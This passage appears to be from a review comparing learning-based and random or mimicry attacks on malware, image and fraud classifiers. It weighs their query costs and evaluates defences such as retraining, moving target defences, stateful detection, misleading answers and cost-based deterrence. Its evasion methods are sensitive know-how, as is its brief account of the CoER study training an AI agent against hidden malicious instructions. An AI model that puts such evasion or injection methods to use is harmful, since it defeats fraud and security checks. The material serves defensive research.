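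With 50 files, a 20-point gap is ten files, and luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 points. The commercial results suggest that REINFORCE beats random choice and that DQN loses to it, but they can't establish either on their own.

### A larger test with a shared list

The strongest evidence that learning helps malware attackers comes from McFadden and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Android detectors. Their random attacker used the same list of changes as their agent but chose at random what to change and when to submit the file. Both attackers saw only the target's labels and had at most 20 queries per file. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times with different random starting points and data splits.

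In the easiest setting, the agent had trained on a surrogate with the same design as the target but built from different data. It succeeded on 96.6% of files with an average of 3.6 queries per file, while random choice succeeded on 62.6% with 10.0. Across all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, most of them mismatched, the agent succeeded on 78.8% of files with 7.4 queries per file, and random choice succeeded on 59.4% with 10.4. Dividing queries by successes gives 3.7 queries per evasion for the agent in the matched setting and 16 for random choice. Over all pairings, the agent needed 9.4 and random choice needed 17.5.

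The gain depended heavily on the detector. In the matched setting, it was about 17 percentage points for two of the seven detectors and 73 points for another, which stopped 83% of the random attacker's files but only 10% of the agent's. A detector that resists random changes can therefore still be weak against an attacker that has learned which changes to make.

The random attacker also did about as well as two of the three existing Android attacks in the comparison. Those two, which relied on a surrogate's scores, succeeded on 57% and 62% of files across all pairings, while the third reached 65%. Scores from a mismatched surrogate can apparently guide an attack little better than chance.

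McFadden and colleagues also rebuilt five older reinforcement-learning designs, including those of Song and colleagues and Quertier and colleagues, and ran them with the same list. Their own agent beat these by 5.6 to 22.2 points over all pairings, so the older designs scored between about 57% and 73%. Random choice scored 59.4%, well below the best of them and slightly above the weakest. This is the closest thing to a recent replication of the older malware work, but it is inexact because the originals attacked Windows detectors and may have worked less well once McFadden and colleagues adapted them to Android.

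### Carrying experience over to new pictures

Domico and colleagues tested whether experience with some pictures helps an attacker with others. They used two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). They split each collection's test pictures in half, trained agents on one half and tested them on the other. The agents attacked three widely used image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16.

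For the version of the attack with a fixed limit on how much it may alter a picture, the success rate rose by up to 13.2% over training, and the average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The version that is instead rewarded for small alterations improved its success rate by up to 9.7%, but it learned to use fewer queries only against VGG-16.

The largest rise in success also came against VGG-16, where the trained agent fooled the classifier on about 61% of its training pictures. If the 13.2% rise means percentage points, the agent started at about 48%. If it is a relative increase, the agent started at about 54%. Either way, it fooled the classifier on about half the pictures before it had learned much. Because the attack discards unhelpful changes, even an agent that proposes changes at random is searching, and most of the trained agent's success came from that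 search.

What the agents did learn carried over to new pictures. In all twelve combinations of attack version, picture collection and classifier, the success rate on the unseen half was no more than 2 points below the rate on the training half, and in several it was higher.

Domico and colleagues then compared their trained agents with the score-based Square Attack, which starts a new search for each input and tries random square-shaped changes. The table shows the agent version with the same limit on alterations as Square Attack. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

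| Unseen pictures and classifier | Agent's success | Square Attack's success | Agent's queries | Square Attack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

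The agent succeeded more often than Square Attack in four of the six cases and less often in the other two. On average, it fooled the classifier on 48% of pictures, compared with 45% for Square Attack. It also needed fewer queries in four cases, though not the same four.

The paper's headline result is larger, at up to 17% more successes with 31% fewer queries. It comes from attacking VGG-16 on SVHN with the version of the agent that has no fixed limit, which succeeded on 65% of pictures with 186 queries. But that agent altered its pictures by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. Domico and colleagues also found that success rises steeply when an attacker may alter pictures more, so the larger changes probably explain some of this advantage. At equal alteration, the agent's lead on VGG-16 and SVHN was 12 points, with 7% fewer queries.

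### Counting the training queries

None of the query counts in the table include training. If training takes T queries, and the trained agent then needs c_trained queries per success where a fresh search needs c_fresh, the number of later successes that would repay the training is

N = T / (c_fresh − c_trained).

Domico and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 policy updates, with one query per step, but they do not give the total number of queries. Suppose each update used 1,000 queries, so that training took 1.2 million. In its best case, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the agent used 91 fewer queries per success than Square Attack, so it would need about 13,000 successes to make up for the training queries. For VGG-16 on SVHN, it used 18 fewer and would need about 67,000 successes. In the two cases where the agent needed more queries than Square Attack, it would never make up for them in this way.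 These estimates somewhat understate the agent's advantage, because averages over successful attacks leave out the queries spent on pictures where the attack fails, and the agent often had fewer of those.

The agent also fools the classifier on many pictures while it trains, so an attacker who can use those pictures doesn't waste all the training queries. That attacker loses only the difference between the agent's early results and those of a fresh search, which is how the learner's early failures were counted in the comparison with mimicry. This loss might be small, since the agent succeeded on about half the pictures against VGG-16 from the start. If the training pictures have no value to the attacker, the agent must later save as many queries as it used in training to break even with fresh searches.

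Whether training helped Anderson and colleagues' agents also depends on whether the attacker can use the evasive files found during training. With the 50,000 queries used for training, a random attacker could have worked on at least 5,000 more files and, at its average success rate of about 15%, got some 740 of them past the detector. The trained agents gained only 1.5 extra successes per hundred files, so they would need roughly 49,000 further files to make up those 740. But the agents also found between 619 and 2,444 evasive files during training, although some may have been versions of the same original. That is probably as many as the random attacker would have found, so an attacker who could use those files would have lost little or nothing by training.

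Detections during training can matter more than the number of queries, because a bank might block a card after each detection. FRAUD-RLA, the card fraud attack, has no separate training phase, so its published success rates already include the attempts that were detected while it was learning.

Training on a surrogate avoids these queries, because the target receives none until the agent is ready. McFadden and colleagues' agent trains this way, and Domico and colleagues mention it as an option for theirs. The attacker then needs enough data to build the surrogate. McFadden and colleagues trained each surrogate on half of a year's apps, which is about 28,000 labelled examples if their dataset is spread evenly over its four years. Android apps are public, unlike card payments, so anyone can collect them and have them scanned. A mismatched surrogate also makes the training less useful. It cut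 the agent's lead over random choice from 34 points to 19.

### Learning afresh for every picture

Krone and colleagues' image attack, RIBA, avoids the problem of training queries in another way. It learns from scratch on each picture, so its query counts include all the learning, even the five random tries it starts with. Krone and colleagues therefore test whether reinforcement learning can improve a fresh search, while Domico and colleagues test whether remembering earlier pictures helps.

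| Pictures and classifier | RIBA, median queries | Square Attack, median | RIBA, mean queries | Square Attack, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50 | 67 | 107 | 147 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 66 | 31 | 239 | 221 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79 | 102 | 311 | 204 |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of pictures in every case, so the useful comparison is how many queries they needed. RIBA needed clearly fewer than Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and more on Inception-v3. On ViT-B/16, it needed 23% fewer queries for a typical picture but 52% more on average. An attacker with one picture might therefore prefer RIBA on ViT-B/16, but attacking a thousand pictures would take about 311,000 queries with RIBA and 204,000 with Square Attack. Square Attack had much lower success rates in Domico and colleagues' experiment, which used different classifiers and a different limit on alterations,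 so query counts from the two papers can't be compared directly.

Krone and colleagues attribute the result on Inception-v3 to Square Attack's starting pattern, which its designers had tuned for convolutional networks such as Inception-v3. The pattern often works almost at once, before RIBA has learned anything. On the hardest 5% of pictures, where both attacks needed many queries, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. A fresh search can thus draw on a good deal of its designers' experience, much as a malware attack does through the choice of modifications.

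On ViT-B/16, RIBA had the lower median but the higher mean, so a minority of pictures must have taken it a very long time. This result points against the otherwise natural conclusion that learning helps on hard inputs and a good first guess helps on easy ones.

One of Krone and colleagues' experiments measures more directly how much RIBA benefits from the classifier's answers. RIBA needed more queries when it could learn from them less often. When it saw each answer before its next try, as it normally does, it needed 107 queries on average against the CIFAR-10 model. When it had to submit eight pictures at a time, it needed 24 batches, or about 192 queries. With 64 at a time, it needed 13 batches, or about 832 queries.

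RIBA's query counts leave out the queries used to choose its settings. Krone and colleagues tuned these settings against the ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-10, where RIBA also had its clearest win. Testing one setting on 200 pictures, three times over, takes about 64,000 queries at RIBA's usual rate. RIBA saves 40 queries per picture compared with Square Attack on that model, so it would have to attack 1,600 pictures to save as many queries as one such test uses. They kept nearly all the same settings for the ImageNet models, so the same tuning served more targets, but the results there were mixed.

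An attacker who skipped this tuning could do much worse. Without the logarithm in its reward, RIBA needed an average of 579 queries against the CIFAR-10 model, more than Square Attack (147) or an older random search called SimBA (233). With the logarithm, it needed 107.

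## When the classifier changes or watches the attempts

An attacker that learns from its attempts overtakes one that relies on mimicry only if what it learned early is still true later. That condition held in the FRAUD-RLA experiments, where Lunghi and colleagues used a detector that never changed and kept no record of earlier attempts. A real defender can change the detector, remember earlier attempts or give false answers, and any of these makes past results a poorer guide to what will work next.

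FRAUD-RLA overtook the best mimic after roughly 1,700 attempts in one case, but it would never have caught up if the bank had replaced the detector after every 300 attempts and nothing learned about the old detector had helped against the new one. It would have averaged 32%, its rate over the first 300 attempts, however long it continued. The mimic would still have averaged 66%, because its rate doesn't depend on learning. This is the worst case for FRAUD-RLA, since two detectors trained on the same payments usually share some weaknesses.

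### Retraining on evasive inputs

The most direct response is to add the inputs that evaded the classifier to its training data, correctly labelled, and retrain it. When Anderson and colleagues did this with their malware detector, the evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%. They warned that the new model may have learned to recognise traces left by the editing tool, in which case it would be no better at detecting malware altered by other means. If they used 200 test files, as in their main experiments, the number that evaded detection fell from 24 to 16, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

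Adversarial training applies the same idea during training, by generating inputs that fool the current model and training on those. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tested it on image classifiers against HopSkipJump, the label-only attack mentioned earlier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 30% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 points, and the attack still succeeded every time.

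Adversarial training did worse on payments. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of adversarial training using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. On a public set of online payments, the ordinary model scored 0.83 without an attack, and the four adversarially trained models scored between 0.52 and 0.61. On real payments from a period that included a wave of attacks, one method raised the score from 0.55 to 0.58 and the other three lowered it. Tan and colleagues explain that these methods prepare a model for small changes, whereas a fraudster can change a payment's features by any amount.

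A defender can also try to retrain before an attack. In a project described by the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, three students modelled the fraudster's best strategy and adapted the classifier to it in advance. Researchers at the same university later reported that such classifiers did better than static ones. This approach depends on predicting the fraudster's next move correctly.

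### Changing the classifier on purpose

A moving target defence changes a system to make it less predictable, whereas retraining changes the classifier to make it more accurate. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) write that such a defence is meant to raise the attacker's uncertainty and costs, and that the defender has to choose what to change and when.

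Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, used data from a large financial institution to simulate a fraudster using stolen cards against a classifier that changes. The classifier was a simple statistical model whose inputs were the number of small purchases already made on the card, the number of large ones, and the size of the current one. The fraudster had 200 cards to learn with and paid $50 for each. At each step it chose a small or a large purchase, up to five per card, earning $5 or $50 if the purchase was accepted and losing the card at the first rejection. Mead and colleagues changed the classifier's threshold at random after every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards, or not at all, and ran each version ten times.

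They measured how much of the attainable profit the fraudster captured, with a loss of $50 counted as zero. A fraudster who made $50 when $125 was possible had captured 100/175, or 57%. When the threshold never moved, the fraudster found the best policy fairly quickly and kept to it. It captured less when the threshold changed every 64 cards, and progressively less when it changed every 32 and every 16. Changing the threshold more often than that made little further difference.

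An abstract example suggests why the benefit of faster switching levels off. Suppose a defender has two classifiers and an attacker has three options. Option A passes the first classifier 90% of the time and the second 10%, option B does the reverse, and option C passes either one 60% of the time. If the defender alternates between the classifiers in long blocks, the attacker loses some attempts after each change while it relearns, but gets back to 90% every time. If the defender picks a classifier at random for each attempt, A and B both pass 50% of the time and C still passes 60%. The attacker's past results are now good evidence about this mixture, so it settles on C and stays at 60%. Fast switching therefore lowers the best success rate available, but once the attacker faces only the average of the two classifiers, switching faster achieves nothing more. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and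 colleagues, 2025) uses fast switching, choosing a model at random for every input.

The Virginia result has several weaknesses as evidence about banks. The classifier was poor, giving a random fraud a higher score than a random genuine payment 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64), when guessing would do so 50% of the time. The simulated fraudster gave old results the same weight as new ones, so it was slow to notice a change. Mead and colleagues measured the fraudster's share of the possible profit, which can fall even as the fraudster makes more money if the possible profit grows. They also don't report how much accuracy is lost by moving the threshold at random, although the threshold must sometimes be stricter or looser than the bank would like.

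In *RESONANT*, Abdel Messih, Cody and colleagues (2024) later trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the bank's side to decide when to switch to another classifier. They report detection up to twice as good as with the alternatives, which included a single fixed model and random switching. If the doubling refers to AUC, which cannot exceed 1, the weaker system must have been scoring 0.5 or less at that point, which is no better than guessing.

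*Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, from 2025, extends RESONANT and measures how much the switching reduces performance. It relies on the flat-maximum effect, an observation from credit scoring that many different models perform almost as well as the best one. In simulations on 80 million real transactions, with varying fraud rates, labelling delays and attacker learning speeds, several well-tuned classifiers performed within a narrow range. Switching among them often reduced AUC by less than 2% in relative terms. The benefit outweighed this loss under heavier attack, particularly when the attacker had a long time to learn.

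A 2% loss in AUC can be larger than it sounds. If the best model has an AUC of 0.95, losing 2% brings it to 0.931, and the share of fraud–genuine pairs it ranks in the wrong order rises from 5% to 6.9%. AUC also averages over all possible thresholds, while a bank uses only those that raise few false alarms. The flat maximum itself may not help the defence either, because classifiers can perform equally well by making nearly the same decisions, and switching between those would hardly disturb an attacker. The defence needs models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes, which similar AUCs do not establish.

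InSecLab's *MORPH-IDS* (2026) tries the same combination in network intrusion detection, using reinforcement learning to change the detector while accounting for both attacks and drift in the data.

### Linking related attempts

An attacker who searches step by step builds each attempt from earlier ones, so the attempts resemble each other even if none looks suspicious alone. A stateful defence records queries and checks them for such a series. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trace this approach to a 2020 defence that kept a separate record for each user. Its design assumed that the defender could tell which queries came from the same person and that attackers would not work together. Blacklight, published in 2022, avoids these assumptions by comparing the content of all incoming queries, whoever sent them.

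Banks can link payments by card. *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) treats fraud as a short burst of related payments, marked by high rates and amounts or unusual times and places. It compares each amount with a range calculated from the cardholder's recent spending, giving older payments gradually less weight. A separate risk score accounts for payment rate and merchant type.

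This helps against someone who uses one card repeatedly. In FRAUD-RLA each payment uses a new card, so a bank can only link the payments by comparing different cards. Exploitation might reveal a link, because a policy that has found a payment that works repeats nearly the same one. A mimic's payments vary more like genuine ones, so comparing cards would probably hurt the learner more than the mimic. But large numbers of honest customers also make similar purchases, and the bank would have to find a few hundred related frauds among millions of payments without blocking those customers.

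### Misleading answers

A defender that suspects an attack can refuse to answer, but a refusal shows the attacker that the defender is suspicious. Giving a plausible false answer avoids this and also corrupts the reward the attacker learns from.

Random errors only slow a learner down. If a classifier randomly reversed 20% of its answers, an option that really succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and one that succeeds 40% of the time would appear to succeed 44% of the time. The better option would still look better, but the gap would shrink from 40 points to 24, so telling the two apart would take about 66 tries of each instead of 22. The reversals would also give one legitimate user in five a wrong answer.

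False answers aimed at suspected attempts can do more damage with fewer drawbacks. If the defence recognised the better option and reported three quarters of that option's successes as failures, it would appear to succeed only 20% of the time, and the learner would switch to the worse one.

A bank can do little to mislead attackers with false answers about card payments, because its answer also decides whether the payment goes through. Falsely reporting a rejection in effect rejects the payment, and the bank may have to honour a payment it falsely reports as accepted. Misleading answers suit systems where attackers send trial queries before the real attack, such as image classifiers and malware scanners.

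### Must the defence adapt too?

*The Adaptive Arms Race* combines these ideas into a general argument for active defence, in which the defender controls the answers as well as the model. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues begin with a classifier that, like most deployed models, answers truthfully and does not change during an attack. Against such a classifier, HopSkipJump is mathematically guaranteed to settle on an altered picture that no small step can bring closer to the original. To keep the alteration large, the defender must therefore sometimes give an answer that differs from the model's true verdict. But an honest user might submit the same picture and deserves a correct answer, so the defender also needs a record of earlier queries to judge the context.

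The guarantee doesn't cover how close the picture will get or how soon. On MNIST, the truthful model with adversarial training still resisted HopSkipJump in 70% of cases after 5,000 queries. So when attempts are limited, an active defence can be useful without being strictly necessary. The point about honest users also applies better to fraud detection than to malware detection. A fraudulent purchase and an honest one can have identical recorded features, but a malicious file is malicious whoever submits it, so a malware detector could in principle judge it correctly without any memory of earlier queries.

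Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that an attacker can learn the optimal way past any defence that follows a fixed rule. They argue that such a rule is part of the attacker's environment, just as the classifier is. If the defence keeps a record of past queries, the environment is harder to observe, but the rule for using the record stays the same. The policy-gradient method needs only one number per attempt, so an attacker can apply it to the classifier and the defence together.

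Their proof assumes more than this conclusion suggests. In the proof, the attacker earns a reward for every query that the defence does not flag, but a defence that gives misleading answers never reveals which queries it flagged. An attacker could also earn the full reward by sending only harmless queries. Following a gradient also generally leads to a policy that no small change can improve, which may not be the best policy. The experiments avoid the first two problems by rewarding the attacker mainly for bringing the altered picture closer to the original.

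If attackers can learn any fixed defence, the defence has to learn as well. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues show that a defence can improve by training against the attacker's best policy while that policy stays fixed. In their proof, the defence earns a reward for each attacking query it flags, so flagging everything would be optimal. Their experiments correct this by also penalising wrong answers to legitimate users. The attacker can then train against the new defence, so the process is not guaranteed to end.

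They call this contest an Adversarial Markov Game. The attacker and defender take turns, legitimate queries arrive at random, and neither side sees everything the other knows. When one side's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary partially observable decision process and can use a standard algorithm such as PPO.

### What happened in the experiments

The defence in these experiments learned to recognise queries that resembled earlier suspicious ones, and answered them with the second most likely class. It used only the content of the queries, not who sent them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested it against HopSkipJump and a random search called BAGS, each in its original form and in a version that learned. An attack succeeded if it reduced the alteration below a set size within 5,000 queries. The table gives success rates over 100 test cases for the models without adversarial training.

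| Attack and defence | CIFAR-10, BAGS | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | MNIST, BAGS | MNIST, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no defence | 5% | 100% | 3% | 73% |
| Learning attack, no defence | 100% | 100% | 78% | 74% |
| Original attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% | 22% | 2% |
| Learning attack, fixed defence | 93% | 85% | 29% | 61% |
| Learning attack, defence trained and then frozen | 30% | 2% | 39% | 36% |
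| Best attack from the row above, defence retrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning, best result for the attack | 5% | 23% | 8% | 36% |
| Both learning, best result for the defence | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Adaptive attackers defeated fixed defences in many of these tests. On CIFAR-10, they got past Blacklight in 98% of cases with BAGS and 78% with HopSkipJump. A defence that stops nearly all of the original attacks may therefore offer little protection against adaptive versions.

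Surprisingly, the table also shows that on MNIST the fixed defence raised the success rate of the original BAGS attack from 3% to 22%, even though the average alteration got slightly larger, as the theory predicts. The learning version of BAGS succeeded 39% of the time against the defence that had trained first and then stopped, compared with 29% against the one with hand-picked settings, so training against one opponent evidently did not prepare the defence for every other opponent.

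The number of queries matters as much as the success rate. The pictures started about 20 units from the original, and a distance below 3 counted as a success. With no defence, the learning version of HopSkipJump reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 to 3.1 after 1,000 queries, 1.3 after 2,000 and 0.4 after 5,000. Against the fixed defence it reached 5.7, 3.6 and 2.1, so that defence mostly delayed the attack. Against the trained and frozen defence it reached only 13.2, 11.8 and 10.7. But the distance was still falling, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that such declines continued beyond 5,000 queries. These query counts are per picture and exclude the queries used to train the attacker.

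In the main tests, half of the queries came from the attacker, and the defences never lowered accuracy on the legitimate half by more than about half a percentage point. Attacks are usually much rarer in practice. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran the trained defences with no attacks at all, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to between 90.5% and 91.0%, which is roughly 7,000 to 12,000 more wrong answers per million legitimate queries. If a payment system lost as much accuracy and one payment in a thousand was fraudulent, these errors would outnumber the frauds by at least seven to one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that retraining for the real frequency of attacks might reduce the loss, but they did not test this.

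The frozen defences in the table, which stopped learning before deployment, suggest that training against an attacker that learns helps but can leave gaps. On CIFAR-10, an earlier adaptive attack built on HopSkipJump succeeded half the time against both Blacklight and the trained defence, but 5% of the time once the defence had trained against that attack. Results for AI agents are more hopeful. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The agent practised against current and past versions of an attacker that was also learning, then studied examples of safe behaviour under such attacks. With the defender frozen, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. The attacker in that test could revise its instructions during a task, but its training had stopped, so the test does not show how well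 an attacker that kept learning would have done.

### Making falsification unprofitable

An attacker can learn a fixed defence and still be unable to beat it. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random with equal probability, an opponent who knows this rule still can't expect to win more than half of the decided games. In game theory, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing only its own. A fixed defence that is part of an equilibrium is an exception to the argument that defences must keep adapting, and Tan and colleagues use this idea in a fraud detector called GAMER.

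GAMER randomly ignores some features of a payment. Suppose that falsifying a feature costs the fraudster C and brings in an additional ΔU if the detector uses that feature, but nothing if it does not. If the detector uses the feature with probability p, falsifying it earns pΔU − C on average. This is zero when

p = C/ΔU,

so the detector uses the feature with that probability, or always if the cost exceeds the gain. If falsifying costs $20 and would bring in $50, the detector should use the feature 40% of the time. Features that are expensive to fake therefore count for more. Tan and colleagues give the age of an account as an example, since six-month-old accounts sold for about $42 and new ones for about $21.

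Ignoring features discards information about honest payments, so GAMER also runs an ordinary model that uses all of them. When the two models disagree more than they normally would, GAMER treats this as a sign of falsification and uses the decision of the model with fewer features, unless the ordinary model has already flagged the payment. On the public online payments mentioned above, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.80 when there was no attack. Square Attack, with 1,000 queries, succeeded 28% of the time against GAMER and 97% of the time against the ordinary model. But Square Attack starts each search from scratch, so the result is weak evidence of how GAMER would perform against a learner that keeps its experience.

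The most realistic test used transactions from a large online payment company. Tan and colleagues trained their models on data from October and November 2022 and tested them on the following two months. Attacks rose sharply in January 2023 after fraudsters found flaws in the company's detector, doubling the company's loss rate that month. Over the whole test period, GAMER raised the F1 score by about 24%, from 0.55 to 0.68 with one type of model and from 0.53 to 0.67 with another. The paper's headline gain of 67.5% comes from a day-by-day comparison, which probably gives heavy weight to days when the ordinary model nearly failed.

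The deterrence depends on knowing the fraudster's costs and gains. Experts at the company set the gain at 100 and the costs of three groups of features at 81, 72.25 and 42.25. The formula would give probabilities of 81%, 72% and 42%, but Tan and colleagues used 90%, 85% and 65%. Their figures are the square roots of the cost-to-gain ratios, and match another estimate of profit from their simulations. At 90%, falsifying a feature from the most expensive group would still earn 90 − 81 = 9 on average, so by the experts' figures these settings reduced the profit from falsification but didn't eliminate it. Detection was less sensitive to errors in the estimated costs. In simulations, misjudging costs by up to 300% lowered the F1 score by an average of 6.5%.

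Tan and colleagues estimate that after the company deployed GAMER, fraudsters' costs rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. Regulatory data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so some of the attacks the company avoided probably hit other companies instead.

A defender without reliable cost estimates could try to learn from the attacks. The defender then has its own bandit problem, choosing among defensive strategies with losses that depend on who attacks. Researchers study this as a Stackelberg game, where the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker then responds. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) reviews methods that limit the defender's regret against any sequence of attackers, even if the defender sees only part of the outcome. Most of these methods assume one attacker per round,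 with a fixed capacity to attack. More recent models include several attackers at once but assume that they follow a statistical pattern. A bank facing a wave like the one in January 2023 could not rely on either assumption.

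## What deployed systems add to the laboratory picture

Lunghi and colleagues write in the conclusion to *FRAUD-RLA* that their attack "does not constitute an immediate threat to any real-world system". A criminal would first have to adapt it to handle non-numerical features, limits on how often frauds can occur without raising an alarm, and other obstacles that the literature does not describe. Lunghi and colleagues still think that reinforcement learning threatens fraud detection, and that the shortage of research makes attackers more likely to find a working method before defenders understand it.

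Nobody seems to have measured how these obstacles would change the learner's results, so any claim about the direction or size of an effect is an inference from how the attack works.

### Five simplifications

The simulated fraudster learns the result of each payment at once, whereas a bank's investigators may block a card later. A simple way to estimate the effect of this delay is to assume that the learner stays at its starting success rate during the delay, then follows the same curve as before. On the curve fitted earlier to one FRAUD-RLA result, the learner starts at 7% and levels off at 80%, while the mimic stays at 66%. Each attempt of delay then adds about 0.73/0.14 ≈ 5 attempts before the learner's total successes overtake the mimic's. A delay of 200 attempts would therefore add about 1,000 attempts to the roughly 1,700 needed without delay.

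Delay can also lead the learner to prefer the worse option. Suppose the detector accepts option A 80% of the time, but investigators later reverse half of those payments. It accepts option B 60% of the time, and none of those payments are reversed. Option A therefore succeeds only 40% of the time, but a learner that counts only the detector's immediate answer will prefer it. Reversals would also reduce the mimic's successes, but they could not mislead it.

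The experiment also provides a new card for each of its 4,000 attempts. A real fraudster would probably run out sooner, which would cut off the later part of the curve, where the learner does best. But a fraudster can sometimes reuse a card after an accepted payment. If every card lasted until its first rejection and its chance of acceptance never changed, the number of cards used would equal the number of rejections. With a 66% success rate, the attacker would then use about 560 cards to reach an overtaking point of 1,660 attempts. This estimate is too low, because the bank judges each later payment against a history that now includes the earlier frauds.

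Frequency limits also make it harder to reuse cards. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues explain that automatic checks block a card if it is used too often. A limit on each card would not affect FRAUD-RLA, which uses each card once, but a limit that linked several cards would slow it down. The learner might need the same number of attempts, spread over a longer time. At 50 attempts a day, 1,660 attempts take 33 days, during which the bank may update its detector.

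The two papers differ on how much such updates would help. *FRAUD-RLA* suggests that they may come too slowly to stop a fast attack. The 2023 paper argues that a limited supply of cards and late answers slow the attacker enough for ordinary changes in the detector to matter. An attacker with unlimited cards would avoid most of this slowdown, and the paper leaves open how many cards would make the threat realistic.

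FRAUD-RLA draws all its features from a normal distribution, which suits amounts but not categories such as the type of merchant. If a payment of $50 passes, one of $55 probably will too, but success with one type of merchant is weak evidence about another. Categories would probably slow its learning unless there were only a few. The mimic can copy categories from genuine payments, so they should hinder it less.

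Finally, the experiment's detector consists of one model and one rule. The system that He and colleagues describe at the payment company Ant International first applies rules and a blacklist, then calculates features and a risk score, and gives analysts a console for investigating suspicious activity. More checks should lower both attackers' success rates. A blacklist would also make learning harder, because a rejection due to a listed card gives the learner no useful information about the amount it chose.

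Human investigators can examine only a small share of payments, and *FRAUD-RLA* treats this as an advantage for the attacker. Amazon's fraud system shows how a company might decide which orders to send them. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, compare the expected profit from passing an order with that from investigating it. If v is the order's price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to an undetected fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer, the system should pass the order when its probability of fraud is below

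(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $5 investigation and a $10 cost for annoying a customer, the company accepts a fraud risk of up to 33% on a $50 order but only 13% on a $500 order. FRAUD-RLA counts every accepted payment equally, so its success rate could be a poor measure of how much money a company with such a rule would lose.

### How the test changes the result

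Using simplified payments also leaves open whether the payments that fool a detector could exist. Zeng and colleagues designed *FraudBench*, published in August 2026, to measure how much this matters. They attacked the same neural networks under different rules, keeping the same limit on how far each feature could change.

In the loosest version, the attack could alter any feature and produce impossible records, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The second version used the same attack but removed the invalid records afterwards. In the strictest version, the attack had to keep each record valid as it ran and could change only features that a real attacker might influence.

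The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. A perfect model scores 1. A model that guesses at random scores the share of bad cases in the data, which is 0.035 for the online payments, 0.006 for the simulated card payments and 0.20 for the loans.

| Data | No attack | Any change allowed | Invalid records removed afterwards | Only valid, realistic changes |
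|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.501 |
| Consumer loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 |

Removing invalid records after the attack makes all three models appear almost unaffected. This is nearly accurate for online payments, where a realistic attacker could do little damage, but badly wrong for loans. Filtering left an average of 3.7 valid loan records that changed the model's classification, compared with 2,832.3 when the attack produced valid records from the start. The first attack was bad at producing valid loan records, so its failure doesn't show that the model could resist an attacker who was better at producing them.

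These counts include both good records that the model began to flag and bad ones that it stopped flagging, so they are not success rates for fraud. The count of 2,832 is about a tenth of the loan test set, based on the published sample sizes. In the online payment test, almost none of the altered records were valid, yet the score after filtering exactly matched the score without an attack. The score after filtering presumably describes the original records, so it doesn't show whether the model resists valid attacks.

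The choice of rules also changed which type of model looked best. Under Square Attack, the black-box search described earlier, the neural network scored highest on the online payments (0.109) and boosted trees scored lowest (0.037). After Zeng and colleagues removed invalid records, boosted trees scored highest (0.548) and the network lowest (0.432). Neither ranking is conclusive, because Zeng and colleagues never ran Square Attack with the strictest rules. Their strictest test used an attack that needs a model's gradients, which boosted trees do not provide.

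Among the defences for neural networks, adversarial training did best under the strictest rules. It raised the score from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments, from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans. Clipping extreme input values lowered the score on both sets of payments and made no difference on the loans. Tan and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made fraud detectors worse. The results may differ because *FraudBench* allowed only small changes to each feature, which is the kind of attack that adversarial training prepares a model for.

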